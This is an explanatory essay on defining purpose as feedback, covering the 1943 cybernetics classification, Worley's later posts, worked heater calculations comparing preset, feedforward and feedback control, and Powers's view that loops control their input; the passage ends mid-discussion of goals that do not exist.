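# Purpose as feedback: optimizing for a target compared with being adapted to hit it

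## What does it mean to define purpose as feedback?

On the feedback account of purpose, a thing behaves purposefully when it senses how far it is from a target and uses the gap to correct what it does next. The target is the value or set of states that the behaviour tends to reach or hold. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, picks up signals from a ship and turns when the ship turns. A clock runs in an orderly way, and its maker had a purpose in building it, but its hands are not moving toward any final position. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used both machines to argue that some purposes belong to a machine's own behaviour, and not only to the people who build or use it.

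The argument bears on an old difficulty about explaining things by their ends, which philosophers call "teleology". Biologists explain a gecko's leaf-shaped tail by its effect, which is to hide the gecko, while physicists explain things by what came before them. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces one long-standing division of purposes back to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it. An organism has an intrinsic one, because it grows, repairs itself and reproduces by its own activity. Machines have extrinsic purposes on this division, but Rosenblueth and his co-authors called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". Nahas thinks this is a mistake and calls it an "artifact model" of purpose, which uses machines as the pattern for understanding organisms.

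### From anti-aircraft guns to purpose

The idea grew out of a gunnery problem. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener volunteered for American war research, and over the next few years he worked on a device to help gunners on the ground hit aircraft (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Planes by then flew at a considerable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner had to aim at the place where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to compute that place from the plane's past path (Wiener, 1948, *Cybernetics*). The pilot could dodge only within limits. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the control surfaces took time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training.

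Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor "was not a success", but it forced Wiener and Bigelow to think about people as parts of a control system, since a man flew the plane and other men usually pointed the gun. They concluded that voluntary action depends heavily on feedback. Wiener gives the example of picking up a pencil. We will ourselves to pick it up, not to contract one muscle after another, and hardly anyone knows which muscles are involved. The hand then moves so that the amount by which the pencil is *not yet* picked up shrinks at each stage. To do this, the nervous system needs continuous information about that amount.

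If this is right, the act should break down in two ways. Without the report, the hand should fail to reach its target. Patients with tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that destroys the sense of where one's limbs are, do fail in this way unless they can use sight or some other substitute. If the correction is too strong, the hand should overshoot, swing back, and overshoot further, as a ship's steering engine does when its feedback is too abrupt. Wiener and Bigelow didn't know whether any patient behaved like that, so they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. He answered at once that the condition was well known, was called purpose tremor, and often went with injury to the cerebellum. A patient with purpose tremor is fairly steady at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

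Wiener counted this as a most significant confirmation. It is respectable evidence about how people reach for pencils, because a theory drawn from servomechanisms predicted a particular disorder that its inventors had to ask about. It is weaker evidence about what the word "purpose" should mean. The three men needed a definition for that, and they reached it through a classification.

### The classification of 1943

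Rosenblueth and colleagues began as broadly as they could. Behaviour is "any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings", and the way to study it is to look at what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving aside how the object works inside. Since almost everything behaves in this sense, the term does no work until one divides it. They divided it four times, each time splitting only the class on the left:

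| Division | Test | Left-hand class | Right-hand class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Does the object itself supply the energy of its output? | a torpedo under power | a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition? | lifting a glass to drink | a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Do signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on? | a torpedo following a ship | a machine set in advance to hit a lamp, though it cannot detect light |
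| Predictive or non-predictive | Does the object head for where its goal is going to be? | a cat running to cut off a mouse | an amoeba following a source, a bloodhound on a trail |

Predictions also differ in order, depending on how many things must be predicted at once. A cat chasing a mouse has to predict only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the stone's path as well, and an archer has to predict still more. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suspected that the ability to make higher-order predictions accounts for part of the difference between humans and other mammals.

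The second of the four divisions, which defines "purposeful", is the weakest. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They called behaviour purposeful if one *may interpret* it as directed to a goal, and admitted that this is vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because of voluntary action. They argued that when we decide to drink, we select a purpose and not a set of movements, and that this is a physiological fact that does not depend on an observer's interpretation.

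The third division needs a precise definition of "feedback", because engineers in 1943 used the word in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input, and this may add to the existing input, as in some electrical amplifiers (positive feedback). In the narrow sense, the margin of error, which is the difference between the object's current position and its goal, controls the object's behaviour so as to reduce that difference (negative feedback). Rosenblueth and colleagues used the narrow sense and reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way.

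So they defined *teleological* behaviour exactly but were less settled about purpose in general. Their table includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast to correct on the way. But they also wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because some signal from the goal must arrive at some time. A signal that arrives only before the movement starts cannot correct an error in that movement, so the two statements conflict as they stand. The clock doesn't help us choose between them, because it has no final condition and the table excludes it at the second division, before the question of feedback arises.

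Most scientists had given up the word "teleology". The three men thought it had a bad name chiefly because people took it to involve a cause that comes later than its effect, as if the hit reached back in time and pulled the torpedo in. Scientists had rightly rejected the backward cause, but they had rejected purpose along with it. The torpedo has a purpose without a backward cause. A signal that has already arrived sets the rudder, the rudder changes the heading, and the new heading changes the next signal. No step depends on the future, and the torpedo can be as deterministic as the clock. This is why they said that teleology is opposed to non-teleology and not to determinism. They offered no theory of causation, which they put outside the scope of the essay. Bateson nevertheless called the essay "a solution to the problem of purpose", a verdict that Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and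 Artifact* quotes.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also wanted one scheme for machines and living things. The two differ greatly in structure (living things contain proteins where machines have metal, and nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second where circuits carry a million), but they saw no difference in kind between the two in their broad classes of behaviour. Engineers had long had steam-engine governors and thermostats. According to Pickering, the new step was to extend the same analysis from servomechanisms to organisms and then to intentional human action. That step founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

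### Worley's version

Nearly eighty years later, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2021) returned to the cybernetic idea in *The Purpose of Purpose* and extended it. Worley starts from a feedback loop, in which a sensor reads a system's outputs and sends a signal to a controller, which changes the system's inputs.

In a heated room, the system is the room with its heater, the output is the temperature, and the input is whatever turns the heater on or off. An old-fashioned thermostat has a strip made of two metals that bends as it warms. When the room is warm enough, the bending strip breaks the circuit and the heater stops. The room cools, the strip straightens, the circuit closes, and the heater starts again. The strip is both sensor and controller, and Worley notes that it is common for one part to do both jobs. Feedback requires that both jobs get done and that the result of each action affects the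 next.

Worley's central sentence says that sensor, controller and system, by interacting, "create a target being optimized for". The contrast is with a target that a system is "adapted to hit on its own", without feedback. A well-made arrow is an example of the second. The fletcher has matched its weight and feathers to the flight beforehand, and the archer has aimed it, so it tends to land where it should. If a gust catches it halfway, nothing in the arrow registers the miss or does anything about it. The thermostat's room can lose heat through an open window, and the heater will run longer. It is convenient to have a word for each: *steering* for moving an outcome toward a target by feedback, and *adapted behaviour* for hitting a target because selection, design or training did the matching in advance. (Worley calls the arrow's way of working "feedforward". Engineers mostly keep that term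 for control that acts on a sensed disturbance or a prediction without sensing the result.)

So far this is a claim about where some targets come from, and one could accept it while thinking that purposes come from elsewhere too. Worley then makes what the post calls a "deep claim", that purpose *is* feedback optimizing for a target. For the two to be identical, every purpose must involve such a loop and every such loop must have a purpose. Worley mostly offers evidence for the first half, arguing that whenever something seems to have a purpose, you can find something to model as feedback, though for a spoon you have to go up a level, to the person who made it. That is much stronger than anything Rosenblueth and colleagues committed themselves to, since they classed their snake's behavior as purposeful but non-feedback.

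Worley also distinguishes purpose from desires and goals. A desire is concrete, such as wanting cake, while the purpose behind it is to stay alive, which requires calories. A goal, such as living to a hundred, can be attained and finished, but a person can care about staying alive for as long as they live. A purpose also doesn't need a definite object, since a person can have compassion as a purpose apart from any particular creature to be compassionate toward. Worley groups purpose with care, concern and meaning.

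This distinction doesn't match the vocabulary of 1943, in which a goal was a final condition. In Worley's terms, the torpedo's hit is a goal because it ends the activity, while the thermostat's endless holding of a temperature looks more like a purpose. The feedback loop is much the same in both, so "goal" is more useful in a wider sense, as the end toward which a system's present behaviour is directed, whether or not the system ever finishes pursuing it.

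Worley's earlier post *The Teleological Mechanism* goes through the 1943 classification directly. Worley tentatively suggests a different test for the second division, counting behaviour as purposeful if it reduces entropy (roughly, disorder) in the system and its outputs. Worley compares the third division to a distinction familiar on the forum LessWrong, between optimizers and adaptation executors. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* gives the usual form of that idea, which is that human behaviour comes from many separate adaptations and doesn't maximize any single quantity. An optimizer for reproduction would work out what leaves the most descendants and do that, whereas an adaptation executor eats sweet things because eating them helped its ancestors, and keeps doing so when sugar is cheap and bad for it.

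The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because whether something steers toward a target or merely behaves as selection shaped it can depend on the target. Sweating, for example, is an evolved adaptation, and no part of the body checks whether it leads to more children, so with respect to reproduction a sweating person is executing an adaptation. But the same person is also regulating body temperature through a feedback loop that works quite well.

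Worley's later draft book chapter, *Fundamental Uncertainty Chapter 7 Why Is Truth Useful*, splits the old notion of purpose in two. "Purpose" now means what a thing was designed to achieve, which requires no feedback. A toaster's purpose is to toast bread, even though it doesn't detect whether the bread is toasted. "Telos" means the goal of a feedback loop, and a toaster has no telos. The chapter therefore drops the 2021 claim that purpose is feedback, at least as a claim about the word "purpose", but keeps the underlying distinction.

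### What a definition has to do

A sensible way to judge a definition like this comes from a comment under *The Teleological Mechanism* about whether the same scheme could define life. We can look at what ends up in the category, and ask whether we are happy with it and whether it seems natural. A definition of purpose should first include the clear cases, such as a person reaching for a pencil or a cat chasing a mouse, and it is faulty if it leaves them out. If it includes them and also the torpedo, we may have discovered that torpedoes have purposes too.

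The definition also has to exclude some things. A roulette wheel has no purpose of its own in where the ball stops, and neither does a stone in rolling to the bottom of a hill. Excluding such cases is hard for anyone who finds feedback everywhere. In the earlier post, Worley lists rocks, planets and water among the things without a teleological mechanism, while *The Purpose of Purpose* counts fundamental physics among its examples of apparent purpose that one can model as feedback.

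A definition also has to specify which target a system has, because any behaviour ends in many states at once. The torpedo that reaches the ship also reaches a particular location, a strong sensor signal and a low fuel level, and only some of these could plausibly be its target. Worley's draft chapter gives the example of an electric kettle that switches itself off when its thermometer shows that the water is boiling. In the chapter's terms, the kettle's purpose is hot water and its telos is a thermometer reading of 100 degrees Celsius. The difference hardly matters if the thermometer is accurate, but if it reads too high, the kettle switches off while the water is still lukewarm, and the definition has to determine whether it has hit its target.

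## How does reaching a target by feedback differ from reaching it without?

Worley's heated room is simple enough to calculate, and the numbers show both what feedback adds and what it costs. If the heater runs at a constant power for long enough, the room settles at a steady temperature:

T = T_out + R·P

Here T is the temperature of the room, T_out is the temperature outdoors, and P is the heater's power in kilowatts. R is how many degrees each kilowatt warms the room above the outdoor air, so it depends on the walls and windows. Let R be 10 °C per kW and the target be 20 °C.

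### Three heaters

The simplest heater always runs at 2 kW. Its installer calculated that 2 kW brings the room to 20 °C on a typical day, when it is 0 °C outside. This is preset action. The heater has no thermometer and, like the arrow, hits its target because somebody matched it to its circumstances beforehand.

A more advanced heater has a thermometer on the outside wall and runs at P = (20 − T_out)/10, which is the room's formula solved for the power. It responds to a disturbance, the cold outdoors, and cancels its effect before the room cools, without ever measuring the room's temperature. Engineers call this feedforward.

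The feedback heater has its thermometer indoors and runs at P = 2 + 0.9(20 − T). It gives 2 kW when the room is at 20 °C, 0.9 kW more for every degree below that, and 0.9 kW less for every degree above it. The 0.9 is the controller's gain, K. Engineers call this *proportional* control because the correction is proportional to the error.

With 0 °C outside, all three heaters keep the room at 20 °C. Now let the outdoor temperature fall to −10 °C. The preset heater leaves the room at 10 °C. The feedforward heater goes up to 3 kW and keeps it at 20 °C. For the feedback heater we have to solve an equation with T on both sides, since the temperature determines the power and the power determines the temperature:

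T = −10 + 10 × [2 + 0.9(20 − T)]

The room settles at 19 °C, where the heater gives the 2.9 kW needed to hold that temperature. This heater can't bring the room all the way back to 20 °C, because at 20 °C the extra 0.9 kW would disappear and the room would start to cool again.

So far a heater without feedback has done best. Then someone leaves a window open, which halves R to 5. The outdoor thermometer still shows −10 °C, so the feedforward heater still gives 3 kW, and the room drops to 5 °C. With the preset heater it drops to 0 °C. The feedback heater raises its output to about 5.3 kW as the room cools and holds the room at about 16.4 °C.

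A feedforward heater can just as easily leave the room too hot. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001) describes someone switching on an oven in a room whose heater responds to an outdoor sensor. If our window is shut again and the oven gives off 1 kW, the room with the feedforward heater reaches 30 °C.

| Conditions | Preset | Feedforward | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
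| 0 °C outside | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| −10 °C outside | 10 °C | 20 °C | 19 °C |
| −10 °C outside, window open | 0 °C | 5 °C | 16.4 °C |
| −10 °C outside, window shut, oven on | 20 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

The preset heater hits the target exactly in the last row, but only because the oven happens to supply the kilowatt needed in the cold weather. Accuracy is therefore a poor sign of feedback, since a heater can hit the target without sensing the room, by good calculation or by luck, and one that senses the room can still miss by a degree. The two kinds of heater behave differently when something happens that nobody allowed for.

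### Dividing the error

The feedback heater's results follow from a short calculation. Let E be the error that the preset heater would leave, which is 20 − T_out − 2R. The feedback heater gives the same 2 kW plus K·e, where e is the error that remains once the room has settled. The extra power warms the room by R·K·e, so e = E − RK·e, and therefore

e = E / (1 + RK)

*Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) derives the same result for a large class of systems. The product RK is the loop gain. In the room it is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so feedback divides the preset heater's error by 10, from 10 degrees to 1. With the window open, the loop gain falls to 4.5 and the preset heater's error rises to 20 degrees, so feedback leaves an error of 20/5.5, or about 3.6 degrees.

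E is a single number that combines the effects of the frost, the window, the oven, and anything else that might happen to the room, so the feedback heater doesn't need a separate rule for each. The division is the same whatever caused the error, even if nobody anticipated the cause.

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Design* explains that feedforward tries to make the difference between two quantities small, whereas feedback multiplies the error by a small number. A difference between two large quantities is small only if both are accurate. At −10 °C the feedforward heater has to supply 30 degrees of warming to match a shortfall of 30 degrees. If R is really 9 and not 10, it supplies 27, and the room is 3 degrees too cold. With the feedback heater, the same change in R lowers the room's temperature by about a third of a degree. At that outdoor temperature, the feedforward heater beats the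 feedback heater only if its figure for R is within 3 or 4 per cent of the true value, and it is hard to know a room's R that accurately.

Feedforward can even be worse than nothing. If R were 20, a heater designed for an R of 10 would turn a 10-degree drop outdoors into a 10-degree rise indoors, and with any larger R the room would vary more than it would with no correction. Smaller errors can combine to reverse a disturbance in the same way. *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2003) gives an example in which the controller's action is 33 per cent stronger than the model predicts and the disturbance is 33 per cent weaker. Together, the two errors make the correction twice what it should be, which leaves a disturbance as large as the original one in the opposite direction.

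Engineers first used negative feedback in electronics to solve a problem much like the open window. In the 1920s the strength of telephone amplifiers drifted over time, partly because their vacuum tubes aged, so calls came through too soft or too loud. Harold Black of Bell Laboratories found a solution in 1927. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, he built amplifiers with far more amplification than they needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of it. If an amplifier has a raw gain of A and subtracts a fraction β of its output from its input, its overall gain is A/(1 + Aβ). With A = 100,000 and β = 0.01, the overall gain is 99.9. If aging tubes cut A in half, it falls only to 99.8. The fraction β depends on resistors, which are much more stable than tubes. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) describes this benefit as making good systems from bad components.

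If we knew exactly how a process responded and nothing disturbed it, we could calculate the right input in advance and would not need feedback. Stevens (2007), in *Control Systems in Engineering, Nature and Society*, lists reasons this fails in practice: parts vary as they leave the factory, they wear, they change with temperature, and wind pushes on the dish of a radio telescope while it follows a star. Stevens rightly treats all of these as forms of uncertainty. Feedback makes it possible to reach the target with less knowledge of the process and its disturbances.

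Every feedback loop still depends on somebody or something having matched its parts to the job beforehand. Somebody had to give the heater its reference value of 20 °C, choose a sensible gain, and connect the wires the right way round. If the heater gave *more* power when the room was too warm, the feedback would be positive and the temperature would move further and further from 20 °C. In a heatwave of 35 °C the heater can only switch off, because nobody gave it a means of cooling. Designing the loop requires knowing the direction of the heater's effect and roughly how large it is, while designing the feedforward heater requires knowing R to within a few per cent and everything that could go wrong.

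### Removing the remaining error

Proportional control leaves the room at 19 °C for as long as the cold lasts. Bechhoefer calls this remaining error "proportional droop". Raising the gain shrinks the error, but no finite gain eliminates it. With K = 9.9, for example, the loop gain is 99 and the room settles at 19.9 °C.

*Integral* control does. It adds a running total to the heater's power, and this total grows for as long as the room is too cold and shrinks for as long as it is too warm. The power becomes

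P = 2 + 0.9(20 − T) + S

where S is the running total. Suppose that the room has settled at some steady temperature. Then the power must be steady too, so S must have stopped changing, and S stops changing only when the error is zero. If the room settles anywhere, it therefore settles at 20 °C. On the cold day S ends up at 1 kW, which is exactly what the preset heater lacked. With the window open it ends up at 4 kW. Nobody has to work out either figure, and the argument didn't use the value of R. Bechhoefer points out that this is a property of the loop itself and does not depend on the details of the thing that it controls.

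The heater does have to be powerful enough. Holding 20 °C with the window open takes 6 kW. If the heater can only supply 5.5 kW, the room stops at 17.5 °C and S keeps growing to no effect. When the window is shut, the heater stays at full power well past 20 °C, until the room has been too warm for long enough to bring S back down. Engineers call this "windup".

James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) distinguished devices that moderate an engine's speed from those that restore it. In a *moderator*, a rise in speed produces a proportional increase in resistance or cut in driving power. The engine then runs above its normal speed by an amount equal to the surplus driving power divided by the strength of the moderator. This excess is another example of droop. In a *governor*, a rise in speed sets a separate part moving, and this part keeps increasing the resistance until the speed is back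 to normal. Within the machine's working limits, the engine returns to the same speed whatever the load. On Maxwell's analysis, Watt's steam-engine governor, with its spinning balls, is a moderator. It made the changes in speed much smaller but did not eliminate them, although *The Engineering of Purpose* describes it as keeping the speed constant.

### What feedback costs

A feedback controller can't act until there is an error. Principia Cybernetica Web concludes that feedback is therefore imperfect by definition, while feedforward could in principle be free of error. Integral control removes only the error that would otherwise last, so a room still gets colder for a while after someone opens the window. This usually does little harm, because the error grows slowly and the heater can start while it is small. When an error would arrive all at once, it is better to act on a prediction, as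 when a person moves because a gun is pointed at them rather than waiting for the shot.

Principia Cybernetica Web also says that the errors of feedforward accumulate until they destroy the system. Errors do accumulate on a ship whose navigator relies on speed and compass alone, since each mistake adds to the earlier ones, but the room with its window open stays at 5 °C and gets no colder.

The more serious drawback of feedback is that it can make things worse by itself. Suppose the room takes two hours to get about 63 per cent of the way to a new steady temperature, the indoor thermometer shows each temperature ten minutes late, and the loop gain is 99. When the room falls a little below 20 °C, the heater responds strongly, but ten minutes late. It then keeps heating for ten minutes after the room has passed 20 °C, because the thermometer still reads below 20 °C. The room gets too warm,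 the heater cuts out, and the same delay lets the room get too cold. Each swing is larger than the one before, until the heater is alternating between full power and off.

Stevens explains the general mechanism by following a signal around the loop. Negative feedback subtracts the output from the reference value. If the signal takes half a cycle to go around, it comes back inverted, and the subtraction inverts it again. The correction for a cold room then arrives when the room is already too warm, and heats it further. If the loop also amplifies the signal, the oscillation grows.

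The delay therefore limits the gain. For a system like the room, Bechhoefer finds that oscillation begins when the loop gain is roughly 1.6 times the response time divided by the delay. With a response time of two hours and a delay of ten minutes, that is about 19. A gain of 9 is safe, and just satisfies Bechhoefer's rule of thumb that the gain should be at most half the value at which oscillation begins. A gain of 99 would need a thermometer with a delay of less than two minutes, so one can't simply turn up the gain until the droop is too small to notice. Integral control has a similar limit, because if the running total grows too quickly, the room overshoots 20 °C before it settles.

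Maxwell described the same thing happening in an engine. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with an adjustable strength. As he adjusted it to regulate more and more rapidly, the governor eventually broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell worked out the condition for avoiding this, and the remedy was to add friction by hanging a weight in a thick liquid. This kind of friction, which engineers call damping, resists the governor only when it swings.

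An ordinary thermostat with a metal strip keeps the temperature oscillating, because it has no intermediate settings and a tiny error switches the heater from off to full power. The swings are small enough that nobody minds them. *Systems Theory in Design* (Dubberly, 2020) includes a chart of a heated house in which the indoor temperature goes up and down around its set point as the heater cycles.

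The dancing governor also helps explain the patient with purpose tremor, whose hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the patient to a machine that steers toward a moving light. If the machine turns too far, the light gives it an even stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots further on the other side and eventually misses the light. At that rate of swinging, they wrote, the feedback has become positive. They guessed that the main function of the cerebellum, the part of the brain damaged in these patients, is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

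The comparison is good evidence that there is a loop. A feedback loop produces growing swings around its target when its gain is too high for its delay, and *Feedforward Design* notes that feedforward carries no such risk. An arrow can miss, but not by overcorrecting, because it makes no corrections in flight. The guess about the cerebellum is less secure. A healthy cerebellum might damp the corrections, as Maxwell's thick liquid does, or it might predict where the hand will be by the time a correction takes effect, and so make up for the delay. Either would prevent the tremor, so we can't tell from the tremor alone which of them the patient has lost.

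Feedback also lets the sensor's errors into the system. In the room, feedback leaves a tenth of the preset heater's error but lets in nine tenths of any error in the thermometer. A thermometer that reads a degree too high therefore leaves the room almost a degree colder than an accurate one would. Bechhoefer shows that these two fractions always add up to one. A higher gain suppresses more of the disturbance but lets in more of the sensor's noise.

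### Why engineers combine the two

The weaknesses of feedforward and feedback are different enough that it makes sense to use both. A heater with two thermometers could run at

P = (20 − T_out)/10 + 0.9(20 − T)

The first part deals with the frost and the second deals with whatever the first part gets wrong. At −10 °C the room stays at 20 °C, as it did with feedforward alone. With the window open it settles at about 17.3 °C, which is better than either method managed separately. With the window shut and the oven on, it settles at 21 °C instead of 30. (Feedback alone gave exactly 20 °C in that case, but only because the oven happened to offset the cold.)

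A better feedback controller can't always replace feedforward, partly because of delay. Faanes and Skogestad cite a result that, even with a perfect model, feedforward can improve on the best possible feedback only if the process responds late or at first responds in the wrong direction.

*Feedforward Design* describes a steam boiler whose drum must stay filled to a steady level, because the pipes may burn if there is too little water, and water may get into the turbine and damage it if there is too much. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure in the drum falls and extra bubbles form in the water, so the level rises even though the boiler is losing water. A controller that measured only the level would begin by cutting the water supply when it should increase it. Engineers therefore also measure the flow of steam out and the flow of water in, and use the difference to match supply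 to demand without waiting for the level to change. Feedback from the level then corrects any remaining error.

How much to rely on feedforward depends on how good the advance information is. Bechhoefer gives the example of a microscope that scans a surface line by line with a fine probe, while a feedback loop keeps the probe at a constant distance from the surface. Neighbouring lines tend to look alike, so Schitter and colleagues used each line to predict how the probe should move along the next. The more alike the lines are, the more strongly one should apply this prediction. One could apply it in full if the lines were identical, but should leave it out if they had nothing in common, because it would then only add errors for the feedback loop to correct.

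One can also make a room's temperature steadier without a controller. Principia Cybernetica Web calls this *buffering* and gives thick walls as its example. They slow the effect of a cold night, which gives a slow heater more time. But they can't keep a room warm by themselves, because with P = 0 the formula gives T = T_out however large R is.

### Two words with several meanings

The room example helps clarify two words that cause confusion in discussions of purpose. The first is "feedforward". In the strict engineering sense, it describes the heater with the outdoor thermometer but not the preset heater, which responds to nothing. Another example is a lamp that comes on at dusk. Dubberly classes it as open-loop (without feedback) even though it has a light sensor. The lamp measures daylight but doesn't affect it. If the lamp's own light fell on the sensor, the same parts would form a feedback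 loop, and the lamp would probably flicker.

In Worley's looser sense, "feedforward" also covers the preset heater and the arrow. Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, likewise treats "feedforward or open loop control" as a single alternative to feedback. This broad usage is harmless when the only question is whether a system senses its results. It is misleading when we ask how a system without feedback copes with change, because the feedforward heater copes well with frost and the preset heater doesn't cope at all.

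Worley's post also mentions a "feedforward ML model", which uses the word in yet another sense. In machine learning, signals in a feedforward network pass from input to output without looping back inside the network. The term describes only the network's internal wiring, so a feedforward network can still be part of a larger feedback loop. For example, one could calculate the heater's power from the indoor temperature. The network, the heater and the room would then form a loop that controls the room's temperature by feedback.

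"Adaptation" is at least as ambiguous. In Worley's usage, a system adapted to hit a target was matched to that target beforehand. Biologists similarly use the word for a trait that natural selection has shaped, such as sweating. But people also say that an animal adapts when it adjusts to new conditions during its life, and that a cell adapts when its response to a lasting stimulus fades back to its earlier level. Principia Cybernetica Web uses the word for what a thermostat does when it keeps a room within a narrow temperature range, which is nearly the opposite of Worley's sense.

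A system can also combine adapted behaviour with steering, on different timescales. Suppose the feedforward heater reads an indoor thermometer once a day, at midnight, and uses the reading only to update its value of R. If someone leaves the window open, the heater gives 3 kW that day and the room stays at 5 °C. At midnight it divides the 15 degrees of warming by 3 kW, changes R from 10 to 5, and increases its output to 6 kW, which returns the room to 20 °C. This heater corrects its own results from one day to the next, but does not respond to the room's temperature between midnights.

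## Where is the target, and what if it does not exist?

Suppose someone puts a small lamp beside the thermometer in the heated room. The lamp barely warms the room, but it makes the thermometer read 5 °C too high. The heater uses integral control, so the reading settles at 20 °C and the room at 15 °C.

The householder, who set the heater to 20 °C, would say that it has missed its target. But it holds the room at 15 °C as firmly as it used to hold it at 20 °C. If someone opens a window, the heater raises its power until the room is back at 15 °C. Until somebody moved the lamp, a visitor who didn't know about it could reasonably conclude that 15 °C was the target.

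| Conditions | Thermometer | Room | Heater's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C outside, no lamp | 20 °C | 20 °C | 2 kW |
| 0 °C outside, lamp adds 5 °C to the reading | 20 °C | 15 °C | 1.5 kW |
| −10 °C outside, same lamp | 20 °C | 15 °C | 2.5 kW |
| −10 °C outside, same lamp, window open | 20 °C | 15 °C | 5 kW |
| 0 °C outside, lamp closer and adds 8 °C | 20 °C | 12 °C | 1.2 kW |

Only the thermometer's reading is the same in every row. The lamp affects the reading as any other disturbance would. It pushes the reading up, and the heater brings it back down by letting the room get colder.

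### Controlling the input

A loop like this controls what it senses rather than what it does. William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, made this claim in a paper written in 1959 and included in *Living Control Systems II*, and it became the basis of his theory of behaviour. He argued that a feedback system's efforts have one "purpose", to keep disturbances from affecting its input.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* illustrates Powers's theory with a car's cruise control, which the driver sets to 65 miles per hour. It senses only the car's speed, not hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer or a tyre that is losing air, and it gives the engine more fuel when the speed drops. We can therefore predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will use, because the fuel has to vary with everything that would otherwise change the speed. If the speedometer reads too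 high, the car will go too slowly, just as our room is too cold.

Some animals seem to work in the same way. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's argument that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which one can test with artificial lights. Wright thought the benefit to the plankton was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely safety from predators. On either view, they steer by light and benefit from something that usually goes with it. Wright called the light level the goal of the behaviour and the benefit its function. In these terms, the heater's goal is a reading of 20 °C and its function is to keep the room warm, and the lamp lets it reach the goal without performing the function.

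Powers thought Wiener's diagram of the feedback loop was misleading. In it, an arrow labelled "input" brings in the desired value from outside. A comparator computes the difference between this and the sensed value, and this error drives an effector, which produces the output. The diagram describes cruise control well enough, where a person sets the desired speed by pressing a button. But a psychologist would naturally take "input" to mean a stimulus and "output" a response, even though stimuli reach an organism through its sensors, which are in a different part of the diagram.

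In his 1971 paper "The Wiener Feedback Model—A Strategic Error", Powers complained that psychologists had fitted feedback into their existing picture of stimulus and response, and so ignored or misdescribed the part of the loop that runs from an organism's actions, through its environment, and back to its senses. One psychology textbook, for example, described feedback as a series of steps in which each response modifies the next stimulus. Powers objected that stimuli and responses are not separate events that take turns. For example, a driver watches the road while turning the wheel.

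Powers put the reference value inside the organism. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that a human driver has no "accelerate" button for anyone else to press. Road signs and passengers can influence the driver only through the driver's senses, and the driver may ignore both, or speed up to annoy the passenger. In Powers's theory, loops form a hierarchy in which higher ones set the reference values of lower ones. A loop that controls arrival time might set the desired speed for the loop that works the pedal.

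The complaint about how psychologists read the diagram seems fair, but moving the reference value inside doesn't change how the loop works. A cruise control also stores its reference value internally once the driver presses the button. The important difference between the car and the driver is what can change that value afterwards. The hierarchy must also have a top, so something other than a higher loop must set the highest reference values.

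### Watt's governor

Some loops have no stored reference value. In Watt's governor, the engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* calls the cruise control identical in function to this device, but the governor has no separate comparator that subtracts the actual speed from a signal for the desired speed. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the weight of the balls, the length of the arms, the way the linkage moves the valve, and the load on the engine.

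It is not even clear that Watt's governor has one particular target speed. The heater with proportional control helps to show why. Its rule was

P = 2 + 0.9(20 − T)

but the rule

P = 3.8 + 0.9(18 − T)

gives exactly the same power at every temperature. We could therefore say that the heater's set point is 18 °C. Its behaviour doesn't favour either number, since the room settles at a different temperature whenever the weather changes. The most we can say is that the heater keeps the room within a narrow range. Watt's governor does the same for the engine's speed.

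Integral control has a definite target, because the running total stops changing at only one reading, however the rule is rewritten. But no part of the loop has to store that number. In a governor that always brings an engine back to the same speed, that speed might just be the one at which a weight balances the outward pull of the spinning parts. So it makes sense to define a loop's reference value as the reading at which it makes no further correction, and to ask separately whether any part of the loop represents that value.

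In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also explain goals without a stored target. They treat an animal's goals as temporary attractors, which are patterns that its sensing and moving tend toward. On their view, the animal can go wrong because its activity has to maintain its own organization.

### Searching for something that isn't there

The 1943 definition of feedback as control by signals from the goal fits a torpedo well, because the ship it follows exists. The definition fits less well when the goal is missing. Tugby, in *Teleology*, gives the example of scientists searching for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Okasha's example is a salmon that swims back to the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. No signal can come from the element or the stream, but the scientists are clearly looking for something, and the salmon's journey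 has the same goal as any other salmon's.

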